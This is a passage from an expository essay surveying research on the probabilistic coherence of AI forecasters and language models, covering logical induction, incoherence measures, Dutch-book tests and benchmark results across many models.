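Their current credences also come to match their expected later credences. This suggests a partial solution to the lemma case. If a system can predict that its credence in theorems like T will rise on average after more thought, it can raise that credence now without finding the lemma.

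These results guarantee very little about any particular day. Changing a logical inductor's prices on any finite number of days leaves it a logical inductor, so it could have credences of 0.6 in a statement and 0.6 in its negation for the first million days. No program can calculate, for every theorem, how long it will take for the theorem's price to stay close to $1. If one could, we could use it to decide which statements are provable, which is impossible.

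Garrabrant and colleagues don't intend their program for practical use. It is extremely slow and can't concentrate on the questions that matter for a decision. They suggest that a version with simpler traders might work in a narrow subject, but they did not test one. Logical induction shows that a program can approach coherence without being logically omniscient, but not that training produces such programs or that they would be nearly coherent by the time anyone used them.

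### Is it always better to be less incoherent?

Even if systems can't be fully coherent, we might still hope that they get closer to it. The philosopher Lyle Zynda compares coherence to the specification for a cylindrical machine part. No machinist can make a perfect cylinder, but the specification still helps us tell better parts from worse ones.

Glauber De Bona and Julia Staffel make the same kind of comparison between credences by measuring incoherence as the smallest divergence from the credences to any coherent set. For the Brier score, this is the squared distance to the nearest coherent credences, which is 0.02 for the weather system's credences of 0.6 and 0.6. This distance is also the largest improvement in accuracy that any other credences can guarantee.

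The earlier proof showed that moving from credences c to their projection π guarantees an improvement of at least d(π, c). No rival f can guarantee more. Since π is coherent, we can use its probabilities to calculate the average improvement from moving to f, which is

d(π, c) − d(π, f)

This is never more than d(π, c), and a guaranteed improvement can't exceed the average improvement. So the measure is the amount of guaranteed accuracy someone gives up by keeping incoherent credences.

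De Bona and Staffel also proved that if the scoring rule is convex, any partial move straight toward the projection guarantees an improvement. The weather system's earlier move to 0.55 and 0.55 is one such move. A rule is convex if the penalty for a credence halfway between two others is never more than the average of their penalties. The Brier and log scores are convex.

But credences that are less incoherent by this measure are not always more accurate. Credences of 0.9 in rain and 0.2 in no rain have an incoherence of 0.005, compared with 0.02 for the weather system. On a dry day, however, their Brier penalty is 1.45, while the weather system's is 0.52.

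Someone could still hold that the less incoherent credences are better in some respect, as a principle called Graded Accuracy Dominance implies. According to this principle, someone is epistemically better off in some sense if the largest guaranteed improvement they are missing is smaller. If we accept it, we can learn something about which credences are better from every comparison on De Bona and Staffel's measure, including some that would otherwise show nothing about this.

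An example about choices makes the principle plausible. Suppose one person picks an option that is sure to be 90 units worse than an available alternative, and another picks one that is sure to be 1 unit worse than a different alternative. The first person seems to have made the bigger mistake, even though their option might turn out better than the other person's. But this example appeals to intuition, and nobody has given a conclusive argument for the principle. The principle also gives little support to the prediction about AI, because training rewards low average penalties rather than guaranteed improvements.

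Limited systems face a further problem, because they may be able to repair only a few credences at a time. Suppose an uncovered sports field will be wet tomorrow if and only if it rains. A system assigns credence 0.5 to rain, 0.7 to no rain, 0.3 to a wet field and 0.7 to a dry field. It detects that its first two credences add up to 1.2 and corrects them by lowering the second to 0.5.

| Credences in rain, no rain, wet field, dry field | Brier penalty if it rains | Brier penalty if it stays dry | Incoherence |
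|---|---|---|---|
| Original: 0.5, 0.7, 0.3, 0.7 | 1.72 | 0.52 | 0.03 |
| One pair repaired: 0.5, 0.5, 0.3, 0.7 | 1.48 | 0.68 | 0.04 |
| Projection: 0.35, 0.65, 0.35, 0.65 | 1.69 | 0.49 | 0 |

The repair makes the first pair coherent but increases the incoherence of the whole set. It also raises the penalty on a dry day. If the chance of rain is 0.3, the average penalty rises from 0.88 to 0.92, while moving to the projection would lower it to 0.85. To find the projection, the system has to consider all four credences together. For long lists with complicated logical relations, finding the projection is at least as hard as checking coherence, because the distance to it is zero only for coherent credences.

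### Agents built from coherent parts

Many AI agents divide a task among several models or several calls to one model. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (Kotawala, 2026) shows how the whole system can then be incoherent even if every part is coherent. For example, one component may give a Republican candidate a 0.6 chance of winning a two-party race while another gives the Democrat 0.6.

Kotawala measures the incoherence of the combined forecast by its Euclidean distance from the nearest coherent one. The square of this distance is De Bona and Staffel's measure for the Brier score. In one case, four components each estimated the chance that a different part of the AI industry would produce the year's largest US startup IPO. The estimates added up to 2.50 instead of 1, and the distance was about 0.75.

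Suppose each proposition belongs to one coherent component, and the agent uses that component's forecast. The paper proves that the combined forecasts are sure to be coherent if and only if the propositions given to different components place no constraints on one another. An agent can avoid incoherence by having every component forecast every proposition and averaging the results, since an average of coherent forecasts is coherent. With four components, though, this takes four times as many forecasts.

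Kotawala tested four models: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-5.4 nano and Llama 3.3 70B. The questions came from a set of consistency tests and from the prediction market Polymarket. Kotawala used software to make each model's forecasts coherent, and then to build 1,876 combined forecasts by picking a model at random for each proposition. Any incoherence in the combined forecasts therefore came from mixing the models' answers.

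| How the propositions were related | Share of combined forecasts that were incoherent |
|---|---|
| Exactly one outcome on a list happens | 94% |
| A statement and its negation | 66% |
| A, B, and "A or B" | 43% |
| A, B, and "A and B" | 33% |

Differences between the models explain only part of this. When Kotawala combined four separate runs of Claude Haiku 4.5 instead, 22% to 60% of the average distance remained, depending on how the propositions were related.

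More capable models made smaller errors, but no less often. Kotawala repeated the test on lists of exclusive outcomes with Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 with reasoning turned off, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Llama 4 Maverick. The average distance fell from 0.118 to 0.072, but 97.8% of the combined forecasts were still incoherent.

Components gave more coherent forecasts when they were shown how their questions were related. On 20 lists, Kotawala first showed each component only its own outcome. In a second condition, Kotawala also showed each component the other outcomes, the other components' forecasts and the rule that the probabilities must add up to 1. The average distance fell from 0.519 to 0.298, and 16 of the 20 lists improved, but none became fully coherent.

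A frontier reasoning model did much better when it could question the components repeatedly and submit the final forecast itself. Its forecasts were coherent in all 200 runs, but it used about 6.7 calls per outcome. Ordinary software that knew the constraints could achieve the same coherence with one call per outcome by projecting the combined forecast onto the set of coherent forecasts, which took about a millisecond.

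On 1,770 forecasts with known outcomes, the software's repair lowered the Brier penalty by an average of 0.018. The average reduction was 0.054 for the quarter of forecasts with the largest distances, and there was no measurable reduction for the half with the smallest. The financial benefit depended on how people used the forecasts. The repair improved the average logarithm of the payoff by 0.168 for bettors who divided their money in proportion to the stated probabilities, but by only 0.006, too small to distinguish from zero, for bettors whose own methods already corrected the incoherence.

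Most of these tests simulated agents by assigning questions at random, and the software received an explicit list of the constraints. An agent that plans in ordinary prose may have no such list, so anyone repairing its forecasts would first have to work out from the text which ones were related.

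## How coherent are the probability judgments of frontier models?

Researchers have also tested whether a single model's probabilities are consistent with each other, usually by asking related questions in separate conversations and comparing the answers. Zhu and Griffiths showed in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024) that GPT-4 and three other models broke the laws of probability in much the same ways as people do, although larger models made smaller errors. Some models from 2025 and 2026 do much better on the simplest laws, and the best are almost exactly coherent on problems they can solve by calculation but less coherent when they have to make their own estimates. An irrelevant remark in the prompt can also make a model's answers much less coherent.

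### Complements, conjunctions and disjunctions

Freedman and Toni (2025), in *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, asked GPT-4o how likely various uncertain claims were, such as one about the average IQ of left-handed people. They also asked about each claim's negation, a more specific version and a more general version. GPT-4o's probabilities for a claim and its negation added up to less than 90% or more than 110% in 59 of 100 cases. It gave the more specific version a lower probability than the original in only 66 of 100 cases, but this figure overstates the incoherence because Freedman and Toni counted ties as failures, and a tie can be coherent.

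GPT-5 did much better in an experiment about elections. *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) compared its answers with those of 553 Americans surveyed shortly before the 2020 presidential election. Each person had given 78 probabilities about whether Joe Biden or Donald Trump would win particular states, alone and in combination. The researchers gave GPT-5 the same questions 553 times, each time telling it to answer as someone with one participant's age, gender, education and home state, and as if the result were still unknown.

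| | People | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| "Trump wins" plus "Biden wins" in one state: average distance from 1 | 0.248 | 0.00004 |
| The four possible results in two states: average distance of their sum from 1 | 1.250 | 0.001 |
| "A and B" judged more likely than A or than B | 58.5% | 18.8% |
| "A or B" judged less likely than A or than B | 57.5% | 18.7% |

The totals may be near-perfect partly because GPT-5 could see its last seven answers. The six single-state questions came first, so if it had already given Biden's chance in Ohio, it could subtract that number from 100 to get Trump's. Questions about combinations were grouped by pair of states, which may also have helped. But after seven of these later questions, GPT-5 could no longer see any of its single-state answers, so the error rate of about 19% for conjunctions is probably a better guide to how well its separate judgments fit together.

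Runs of GPT-5 with more conjunction errors also had more disjunction errors, with a correlation of 0.97, compared with 0.03 among people. Imannezhad and colleagues suggest that a single mechanism causes both. One simple possibility is that GPT-5's probabilities for a statement and its negation add up to 1. One of the two candidates wins each state, so "Biden wins Ohio or Missouri" is the negation of "Trump wins both". Suppose GPT-5 gives Trump a 0.75 chance of winning Ohio and a 0.78 chance of winning both states, which is a conjunction error of 0.03. If it follows the negation rule, it will give Biden a 0.25 chance of winning Ohio and a 0.22 chance of winning at least one of the two states. Following the rule would therefore produce a disjunction error of the same size rather than remove the original error.

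GPT-5 had learned the 2020 result in training, which might have made the task easier. The researchers repeated part of the experiment with unnamed candidates in the 2028 election. The error rates were even lower, at 12.9% for conjunctions and 14.7% for disjunctions, so knowledge of the result does not explain GPT-5's advantage over people.

### Good outcomes and bad outcomes

Models are less reliable on complementary probabilities when they can't see their other answer. In *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) gave 16 models descriptions of 60 everyday situations, such as a student preparing for an exam who finds some topics less familiar than others. They asked for the probability of the good outcome in one request and the bad outcome in another. The two should add up to 100%. The average total was 110.0% for GPT-5.4, 104.2% for Gemini Pro 3.1 and 94.9% for Claude Opus 4.6. It was above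 100% for 14 of the 16 models and highest for GLM-4.7-flash, at 116.6%.

Cho and Koshiyama call it optimism when a model's probabilities for a good outcome and the opposite bad outcome total more than 100%, but a model can exceed 100% by overrating either one. In a smaller run, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave good outcomes an average probability of about 50% and bad ones about 56%. That total of 106% counts as optimism, although it is no evidence that the model is hopeful. The totals are good evidence that a model is incoherent, but they only weakly indicate why.

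When the description stated the chance outright, such as a 25% acceptance rate, every model repeated it, and the average error disappeared. So the models can handle a probability and its complement correctly. The incoherence appears when they have to estimate the probability themselves, separately for each question.

Later training changed these totals without reliably improving them. Cho and Koshiyama compared models that had only been pretrained with versions trained further as chatbots. The total fell in all five Qwen pairs, from 116.1% to 99.9% for Qwen3-14B, but also from 87.6% to 78.6% for Qwen3-1.7B. It rose in all four Llama pairs, including from 96.9% to 112.2% for Llama-3.1-70B. The Llama comparison is less reliable for the two largest models, because the versions without chatbot training often failed to answer in the required format.

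Conjunction errors were less common. In English, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini Flash 3 made none, while Claude Haiku 4.5 made them 5% of the time and Mistral Large 10%. The same five models did worse on a test that varied the strength of the evidence for an outcome. Stronger evidence should have raised the outcome's probability, but the models reversed the expected order in 28% to 33% of comparisons. Among the three models tested in ten languages, the reversal rate ranged from 26% to 47%.

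Cho and Koshiyama count these reversals as violations of the axioms, but a reversal need not be incoherent. Suppose a model gives a student a 60% chance of passing after 10 hours of study and a 55% chance after 20 hours. A single probability distribution could produce both numbers, since no law of probability requires extra study to help. The reversals are a good reason to distrust the models' forecasts, but they aren't evidence against the prediction that capable systems will be coherent.

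### Probabilities that depend on an unknown fact

A model can respect one law of probability and break another. In *Beyond Calibration*, for example, Jev was much closer to coherence on negation than on its separate probabilities for three exclusive labels. A more demanding test is the law of total probability, which connects a probability with the cases that could produce it:

P(X) = Σ P(z) P(X | z)

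Here z is a possible answer to another question, and P(X | z) is the probability of X if that answer is correct. In *Latent Coherence*, Peter Potash tested the law on problems in which the model has to infer z from evidence. In one problem, the question is whether a textile plant will close. Several news sources have reported on it, and the model is given how often each was right in the past. A careful source is right 85% of the time and a careless one 55%. One source, the Gazette, has reported that the plant will stay open.

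The correct probability that the Gazette is careful is 0.258. The plant has a 0.114 chance of closing if the Gazette is careful and a 0.374 chance if it is careless. The overall chance is therefore

0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

Potash asked the model for each of these probabilities in a separate conversation. He then compared its direct answer for the plant with the probability implied by its other four answers.

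Potash's interest came from Scientist AI, which the research organization LawZero is developing. Its training penalizes it for assigning inconsistent probabilities to possible explanations of the data. None of the seven models in the test were trained this way, so any coherence they showed must have had another source.

The test measures the gap, or residual, between a model's direct answer and the probability implied by its other answers. Residuals are in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). If the other answers imply 0.307 and the model directly answers 0.35, the residual is about 0.20. Near a probability of 0.5, a residual of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. The same difference in percentage points gives a larger residual near 0 and 1, where a change from 1% to 2% doubles the probability.

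| Model | Average residual | Persistent part | Effect of rewording | Average error | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.34 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 4,400 |
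| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.53 | 0.41 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 1,100 |

The direct answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed from their implied answers by only 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points on average. Training that corrected errors this small would improve accuracy very little. Suppose a model's credence that the plant will close is 0.015 higher than the sum of its credences in "it will close and the Gazette is careful" and "it will close and the Gazette is careless". Spreading the correction evenly over the three credences is guaranteed to improve the Brier score by 0.015²/3, or 0.000075.

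The models did best when the problem supplied every number. On the simpler problems of this kind, no model's average residual was above 0.055. Potash also used harder problems about claims with several parts, such as whether an invented company publishes an invented author who writes about certain subjects. GPT-6.1 Sol's average residual on these was 0.012 when the problem stated the probabilities and 0.164 when it used phrases such as "almost always correct". Claude Haiku 5.5's averages were 0.376 and 0.798.

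This fits the earlier argument that accurate answers to linked questions are coherent because they come from one distribution. If a model calculates every answer correctly, the answers will be coherent even if it never compares them. But when a problem is worded with "usually" instead of a number, the model has to supply the number, and nothing makes it supply the same one in each conversation.

### Wording and persistent errors

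A residual can arise because the model's answers change with the wording of the question. To measure this, Potash asked some questions in three forms, such as "What is the probability that…" and "How likely is it that…". If a problem's residuals under the three wordings are 0.3, 0 and −0.3, they average zero and show no lasting conflict, whereas a residual of 0.3 under every wording shows a conflict that rewording doesn't remove.

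Even an average over three wordings contains some noise. If σ² is the variance that rewording causes and r̄ is a problem's average residual, the persistent part for the whole set is

√(average of r̄² − σ²/3)

The persistent part can be larger than the average residual because squaring gives more weight to large errors. DeepSeek V4-Pro was almost exact on most problems but consistently wrong on a few, so its persistent part was 0.27 although its average residual was 0.15.

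Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 had the same average residual for different reasons. Much of GLM's came from rewording, so averaging its answers to several versions of a question should reduce it. Gemini had larger conflicts that persisted across rewordings. The persistent part was statistically clear for Gemini, Haiku, DeepSeek and GPT-6.1 Sol, though GPT's was small. The estimates come from only 83 comparisons per model, and Claude Opus 5.5's estimate of zero is compatible with a true value as high as 0.14.

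Persistent errors mostly varied from problem to problem. On average, Haiku's and DeepSeek's direct answers were slightly higher than their implied answers, and Gemini's were slightly lower. Adding or subtracting a constant therefore wouldn't fix most of the incoherence.

Potash calls only the persistent part "incoherence" and the rest instability. But a model that gives a proposition a probability of 0.5 under one wording and 0.6 under another doesn't have one consistent credence in it. If we treat a model's credences as its dispositions to answer, this variation is incoherent too, and a scoring rule penalizes it. Some of the variation may be random, though, since Potash asked each wording only once.

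### Accuracy and reasoning length

Within every model, direct answers tended to be less accurate on problems with larger residuals, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. The average error was two to five times as large when the residual was above 0.5 as when it was below 0.1. An investigator could therefore use incoherence to flag doubtful answers without knowing the correct ones.

Part of this relationship is arithmetic. If a model's direct answer and its implied answer are 0.6 apart in log-odds, at least one must be off by 0.3 or more. A large residual therefore means at least one answer has a large error, but it doesn't show which one. The direct answer was usually worse on Gemini's most incoherent problems, while the implied answer was usually worse on Haiku's and DeepSeek's.

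More coherent models also tended to be more accurate. Across the seven models, the rank correlation between average residual and average error is about 0.85. But Gemini and GLM, for example, had equal residuals and average errors of 0.73 and 0.41. Even GPT-6.1 Sol's average error was about four times its average residual. Some of that error comes from the verbal problems, where the "correct" answer depends on the hidden number that Potash had in mind for a word like "usually".

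Longer reasoning was not associated with greater coherence. The two most coherent models used the fewest tokens, and DeepSeek used about 40 times as many as GPT-6.1 Sol. These models differ in many other ways, so Potash also compared the three wordings of each question within a single model. Wordings that led to longer reasoning produced no more or less coherent judgments, with correlations from −0.08 to 0.13. But this comparison relied on naturally occurring differences in length, so it did not test whether raising a model's reasoning setting would make it more coherent.

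Replacing a model's direct answer with its implied one would make its answers satisfy the law of total probability, but whether this improves accuracy depends on the task. Across all of Potash's problems, the implied answer was closer to the truth only 39% to 49% of the time, depending on the model. In *Partition, Prompt, Aggregate*, Wolf, Kleine Buening and colleagues (2026) repeatedly split a population of people into smaller groups, asked frontier models about each group, and combined the answers into an estimate for the whole population. The combined estimates often disagreed with the models' direct ones. When the models answered as members of particular groups, the combined estimates were often closer than the direct ones to data from real people.

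Wolf and colleagues conclude that the models have information about the smaller groups that they don't reliably use when estimating for the whole population. In such cases, breaking a question into parts draws out more of that information. In Potash's problems, the model is already given all the evidence, and each extra question is another chance to make a mistake.

### Guaranteed profit from a large set of questions

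Tests of single laws can miss conflicts that involve many answers. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Isaiah Andrews and Suproteem Sarkar check a whole set of answers at once by calculating how much a bettor could be sure to win from them. They show a model a stock's last 60 daily returns and divide the possible returns for the next day into four ranges: large fall, small fall, small rise and large rise, with the line between small and large at one standard deviation. The model gives a probability for each of the 14 possible combinations of one, two or three ranges, each in a separate conversation.

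Let pᵢ be the model's probability for event i, and let bᵢ be the payout of the ticket that the bettor buys on it. A negative bᵢ means that the bettor sells the ticket. Let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 if it does not. The bettor's profit in outcome j is

Σ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ)

The bettor chooses the tickets to maximize the lowest of these four profits, with the absolute values of the payouts adding up to at most $1. This is a linear program, which computers can solve exactly and quickly. This guaranteed profit is zero if and only if the 14 probabilities are coherent. The limit on payouts keeps the profit finite. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) needs no limit because it only tests whether a Dutch book exists. As with the earlier adversaries whose bets were limited, the guaranteed profit equals the smallest correction that would make the answers coherent, measured by the largest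 change to any one answer.

In one unusually incoherent case, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a small fall in a stock and 0.3833 to a small rise. It gave 0.8167 to "a small fall or a small rise", when it should have given the sum of the first two, 0.7833. At those odds, a bettor can buy a $100 ticket on each separate outcome for $78.33 in total and sell a $100 ticket on "a small fall or a small rise" for $81.67. The payouts cancel whatever the stock does, so the bettor keeps $3.34, or about 1.1% of the tickets' combined face value of $300.

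The model gave probabilities of 24/60, 23/60 and 49/60, and the prompt listed 60 past returns. The model probably counted the returns in each range and made a mistake, since 24 and 23 add up to 47, not 49. If so, the incoherence came from careless counting and tells us little about whether the model holds conflicting beliefs. The guaranteed Brier gain from fixing these three probabilities is only about 0.0004.

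Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models on 100 pairs of a stock and a date. The models included Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5, three versions of GPT-5.6, and several open-weight models. The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2% of the stakes for GPT-OSS-120B to 19.9% for Mistral Small 3.2. Making a typical set of Mistral's answers coherent would require changing at least one of them by about 20 percentage points.

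Accuracy varied much less, with every model's average Brier score per question between 0.197 and 0.216. Daily stock returns are hard to predict, so good forecasters can score only slightly better than others. If returns followed a normal distribution with a mean of zero, someone who knew only this would expect a score of about 0.205.

The more coherent models were still usually more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. The dominance theorem explains some of this. If the nearest coherent answers differ from a model's by 0.2 on some probability, moving to the Brier projection must lower the total penalty by at least 0.2², or 0.04, an average of about 0.003 over the 14 questions. The scores span only 0.019, so incoherence alone can explain a noticeable part of a weak model's poor score. But for GPT-OSS-120B, this minimum reduction is close to zero. Some models may also have seen the actual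 returns during training, which would affect their accuracy scores.

### How prompts change coherence

Andrews and Sarkar tested changes to the prompt on GPT-OSS-120B. When they gave it all 14 questions at once, the guaranteed profit fell almost to zero, about the level that rounding would produce. Asking about an event and its complement together also made the answers more coherent, but asking about two less closely related events together made them less coherent than asking about each one alone.

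GPT-OSS-120B can produce coherent answers when it is shown how the questions are related, as Kotawala's components could to some extent. This is useful to anyone who knows in advance which questions matter, but it doesn't make the model's answers coherent when the questions are asked separately, and most people ask one question at a time.

More closely linked questions revealed more incoherence. The researchers asked about two stocks, then added 16 questions about what both would do on the same day. This raised the guaranteed profit by 0.24% of the stakes. Adding questions can never lower this measure, so the researchers also compared sets of eight questions with looser and tighter logical links. The guaranteed profit was higher for the tighter sets, by about 0.1% of the stakes for two stocks and 0.2% for two days. These differences are small, but the average profit for one stock was only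 0.2%.

Some irrelevant additions to the prompt made the answers much less coherent. The researchers added a note in which the person asking for the forecast mentioned, for example, having had coffee, feeling scared about the stock, or having a phone battery at 70%. Six of the seven notes clearly increased incoherence. The largest increases, up to about tenfold, came from a note expressing optimism and one in which the person admitted knowing little about forecasting but guessed a probability of around 70%.

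A remark like this can make a model's answers incoherent by shifting them all in the same direction. Suppose a model would give an event 0.4 and its complement 0.6, but each answer moves a tenth of the way toward 0.7. The answers become 0.43 and 0.61, which sum to 1.04, and the guaranteed profit is 2% of the stakes, about ten times GPT-OSS-120B's normal average. The optimistic note might be weak evidence about the stock, but evidence that raises the probability of an event should lower the probability of its complement.

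Telling the model how many past returns fell into each range made it more coherent, but naming the company made it slightly less coherent, and adding a news headline made it much less so. The answers were also less coherent for dates two, five or ten years ahead, with average profits of 0.7% to 0.8%. Averaging several answers to the same question helped only a little, because GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer in all five runs 95% of the time.

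### Why an older model came first

GPT-OSS-120B came out in August 2025, before many of the models it beat. If coherence simply followed general capability, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol should have beaten it. Andrews and Sarkar chose it for their detailed tests because it had looked especially coherent on other data, so its good result here was probably not luck.

Its method may have suited the task. A model that answers each question by counting past returns will be coherent as long as it counts correctly, because proportions obey the laws of probability. The very stable answers are consistent with this explanation. So is the fact that GPT-OSS-120B's answers became much less coherent when the researchers told it to start from the proportions and then apply its own judgment. A more capable model that adjusts each forecast separately could be less coherent for the same reason, although nobody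 has checked whether the newer models did this.

The test conditions could also have affected the ranking. Each model used its provider's default reasoning setting, and some may have reasoned much more than others. Andrews and Sarkar did not repeat their prompt experiments on the other models, so GPT-OSS-120B might lose its lead when a prompt includes a headline or an irrelevant remark.

It has no such lead on everyday situations. In Cho and Koshiyama's test, its probabilities for good and bad outcomes added up to 106.3% on average. Five of the other 15 models, including Gemini Pro 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.6, had average totals closer to 100%. To make a pair that totals 106.3% coherent, at least one of the two answers has to change by 3.15 percentage points or more. That is about 15 times the average correction its answers about stocks needed.

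These studies all measure stated probabilities, and token probabilities or probes might rank the models differently. The studies also tested different models on different tasks. The stock and everyday tests did not include the most coherent large models in Potash's study, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Those models' small residuals come from 90 problems, all of which supplied the relevant evidence in the prompt. Many forecasting questions require a model to decide what evidence matters, and it could decide differently from one related question to the next.

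## Do scale, accuracy and training bring coherence?

We can't learn what makes some frontier models more coherent than others by comparing them. In *Dutch Books for Language Models* and *Latent Coherence*, the more coherent models were usually more accurate, but they also differed in size, data and training methods. The prediction is that pressure toward better performance produces coherence, so the ideal test would be to train one model to be more accurate, without rewarding coherence, and measure its coherence before and after. One study comes close to this. Others compare models of different sizes, compare forecasters of different accuracy, or train for coherence directly.

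### Larger models

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, tested whether larger models respond to evidence more coherently. Bayes' theorem says how evidence E should change the odds between two hypotheses, A and B:

P(A | E) / P(B | E) = P(E | A) / P(E | B) × P(A) / P(B)

In one of their examples, a speaker names a favorite author. Suppose a model assigns equal probability to Jane Austen and William Shakespeare. Suppose it also treats a speaker who favors Austen as eight times as likely to enjoy reading "social observers" as one who favors Shakespeare. Given that the speaker does enjoy them, the model's odds should be 8 to 1 in favor of Austen, or a probability of 0.89 if these are the only two candidates.

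Imran and colleagues read each of these probabilities from a model's token probabilities in a separate run. In 6,460 cases, they compared the change in log-odds that the theorem required with the actual change, and measured coherence by the correlation between the two. They also calculated the slope of the relationship, which would be 1 if every change were the right size. All the models had only been pretrained.

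| Model family | Parameters, smallest and largest listed (billions) | Correlation | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.14 and 1.6 | 0.48 and 0.60 | 0.35 and 0.33 |
| Pythia | 0.21 and 12.0 | 0.51 and 0.68 | 0.34 and 0.40 |
| Falcon 3 | 1.7 and 10.3 | 0.59 and 0.69 | 0.30 and 0.35 |
| Llama 3 | 1.2 and 8.0 | 0.66 and 0.74 | 0.38 and 0.46 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.1 and 14.8 | 0.67 and 0.74 | 0.39 and 0.48 |

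Within each family, larger models were more coherent, except for one pair of GPT-2 models. Across all models, coherence correlated at 0.91 with the logarithm of the number of parameters. It also rose with scores on four of six capability benchmarks. But size can't be the only cause, because the Llama model with 1.2 billion parameters was almost as coherent as the Pythia model with 12 billion. Longer training also seemed to make the Pythia models more coherent, but that trend was not statistically significant.

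A high correlation doesn't mean the updates are the right size. If a model always moved its log-odds by 0.46 of the required amount, its correlation would be a perfect 1, but in the Austen example it would end up with odds of only 2.6 to 1, or a probability of 0.72. Imran and colleagues considered measuring the average error instead, but a model that gave every token the same probability would get a perfect score without responding to evidence. They suspect that an earlier study found no improvement in Bayesian consistency between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 because it used an error-based measure.

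These probabilities are also predictions of text. The researchers put the author's name before the evidence to measure how likely the evidence is for each author, and after it to measure the updated credence. Even a perfect predictor of text would satisfy the equation only if the order of the sentences carried no information about the author. A model can therefore fail to satisfy the equation even if its credences about everything other than what people write are coherent.

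*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) applied the same measure to models playing games. In the early rounds, credences estimated from the models' internal states changed in a much more Bayesian way than the models' stated credences. Updates became less Bayesian as the games went on, so a good score in a short exchange may not carry over to a long one.

Other kinds of coherence don't improve steadily with size. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) asked models each question 16 times and measured confidence as the share of answers that agreed. Among Llama 3 models, the average difference in confidence between wordings of the same question rose from 0.25 at 1 billion parameters to 0.63 at 70 billion. The test covered only 35 facts, and the researchers sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which can exaggerate differences. Still,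 the results don't suggest that larger models are less sensitive to wording.

Better prediction of text could even increase this sensitivity. In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, Daniel Dragonevskiy imagines a body of text by two authors who disagree about a claim. The one who accepts it wrote 70% of the formal text, and the one who rejects it wrote 70% of the casual text. The best predictor gives the claim a probability of 0.7 after a formal question and 0.3 after a casual one. Consider a ticket that pays $100 if the claim is true. A bettor can buy it from the predictor for $30 after a casual question, sell it back for $70 after a formal one, and keep $40 whether or not the claim is true. A weaker predictor that missed the difference in style would give 0.5 both times and lose nothing. Scale brings a model closer to the best predictor, so we can't rely on scale to remove this incoherence.

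Matta and colleagues also report that a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters broke a law of probability on 31% of two-step questions, such as "Who is married to the director of this film?" They argue that a model should be at least as confident when an easier version of the question names the director. The 31% figure probably overstates the problem, because a model can coherently be less confident if the easier version names a director it didn't expect. Suppose the model is almost sure that Smith directed the film and is married to Lee, so it answers "Lee" with 90% confidence. If the easier version says that Jones was the director, the model may have no idea who Jones married, and its confidence can drop to 30% without any incoherence.

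Their test of the multiplication rule for probabilities has the same weakness, since a model can reach its answer through a different director. Asking Llama 3 8B to think step by step reduced its average error on that test from 0.244 to 0.144 but barely changed its sensitivity to wording.

### More accurate forecasters

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested whether coherent forecasters are also accurate. They used eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, and ran some both with and without step-by-step reasoning. The questions came from prediction markets and news reports and concerned events after the models' training data ended. For each question, they generated related ones, such as its negation, asked the model about each separately, and applied ten consistency checks to the answers.

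Their main measure imagines a trader who replaces a model's forecasts with better ones and earns a dollar for each unit by which the log penalty falls. A set of forecasts is as incoherent as the largest profit the trader can guarantee. This is the guaranteed gain from the dominance theorem, calculated with the log score. For credences of p in a claim and q in its negation, it equals

−2 log(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

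For the weather system's credences of 0.6 and 0.6, the result is 0.041, the difference between the log penalties given earlier (about 1.43 and 1.39). Missing a total of 1 by the same amount gives a larger result when the credences are near 0 or 1. For example, 0.5 and 0.6 give 0.010, while 0.89 and 0.01 give 0.057, though both pairs miss by 0.1.

The table shows how closely this measure tracked the forecasters' Brier scores. A positive number means more coherent forecasters tended to be more accurate.

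| Check | Prediction-market questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B given A) equals P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| "A and B" is within the limits set by A and B | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| A claim and its negation add up to 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| "A or B" is within the limits set by A and B | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Coherence on conditional probabilities best indicated accuracy. On the news questions, forecasters who were more coherent on negation, the simplest law, were slightly less accurate.

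General ability may explain much of the overall relationship between coherence and accuracy. Paleka and colleagues found that the models' Brier scores had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with their error rates on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, not far below the 0.62 and 0.49 for coherence. Incoherence also reduces accuracy directly, but not by much. For o1-mini, the average guaranteed gain on a claim and its negation was about 0.07, or 0.035 per question. Someone who always says 50% has a log penalty of 0.69 per question, about 20 times as large.

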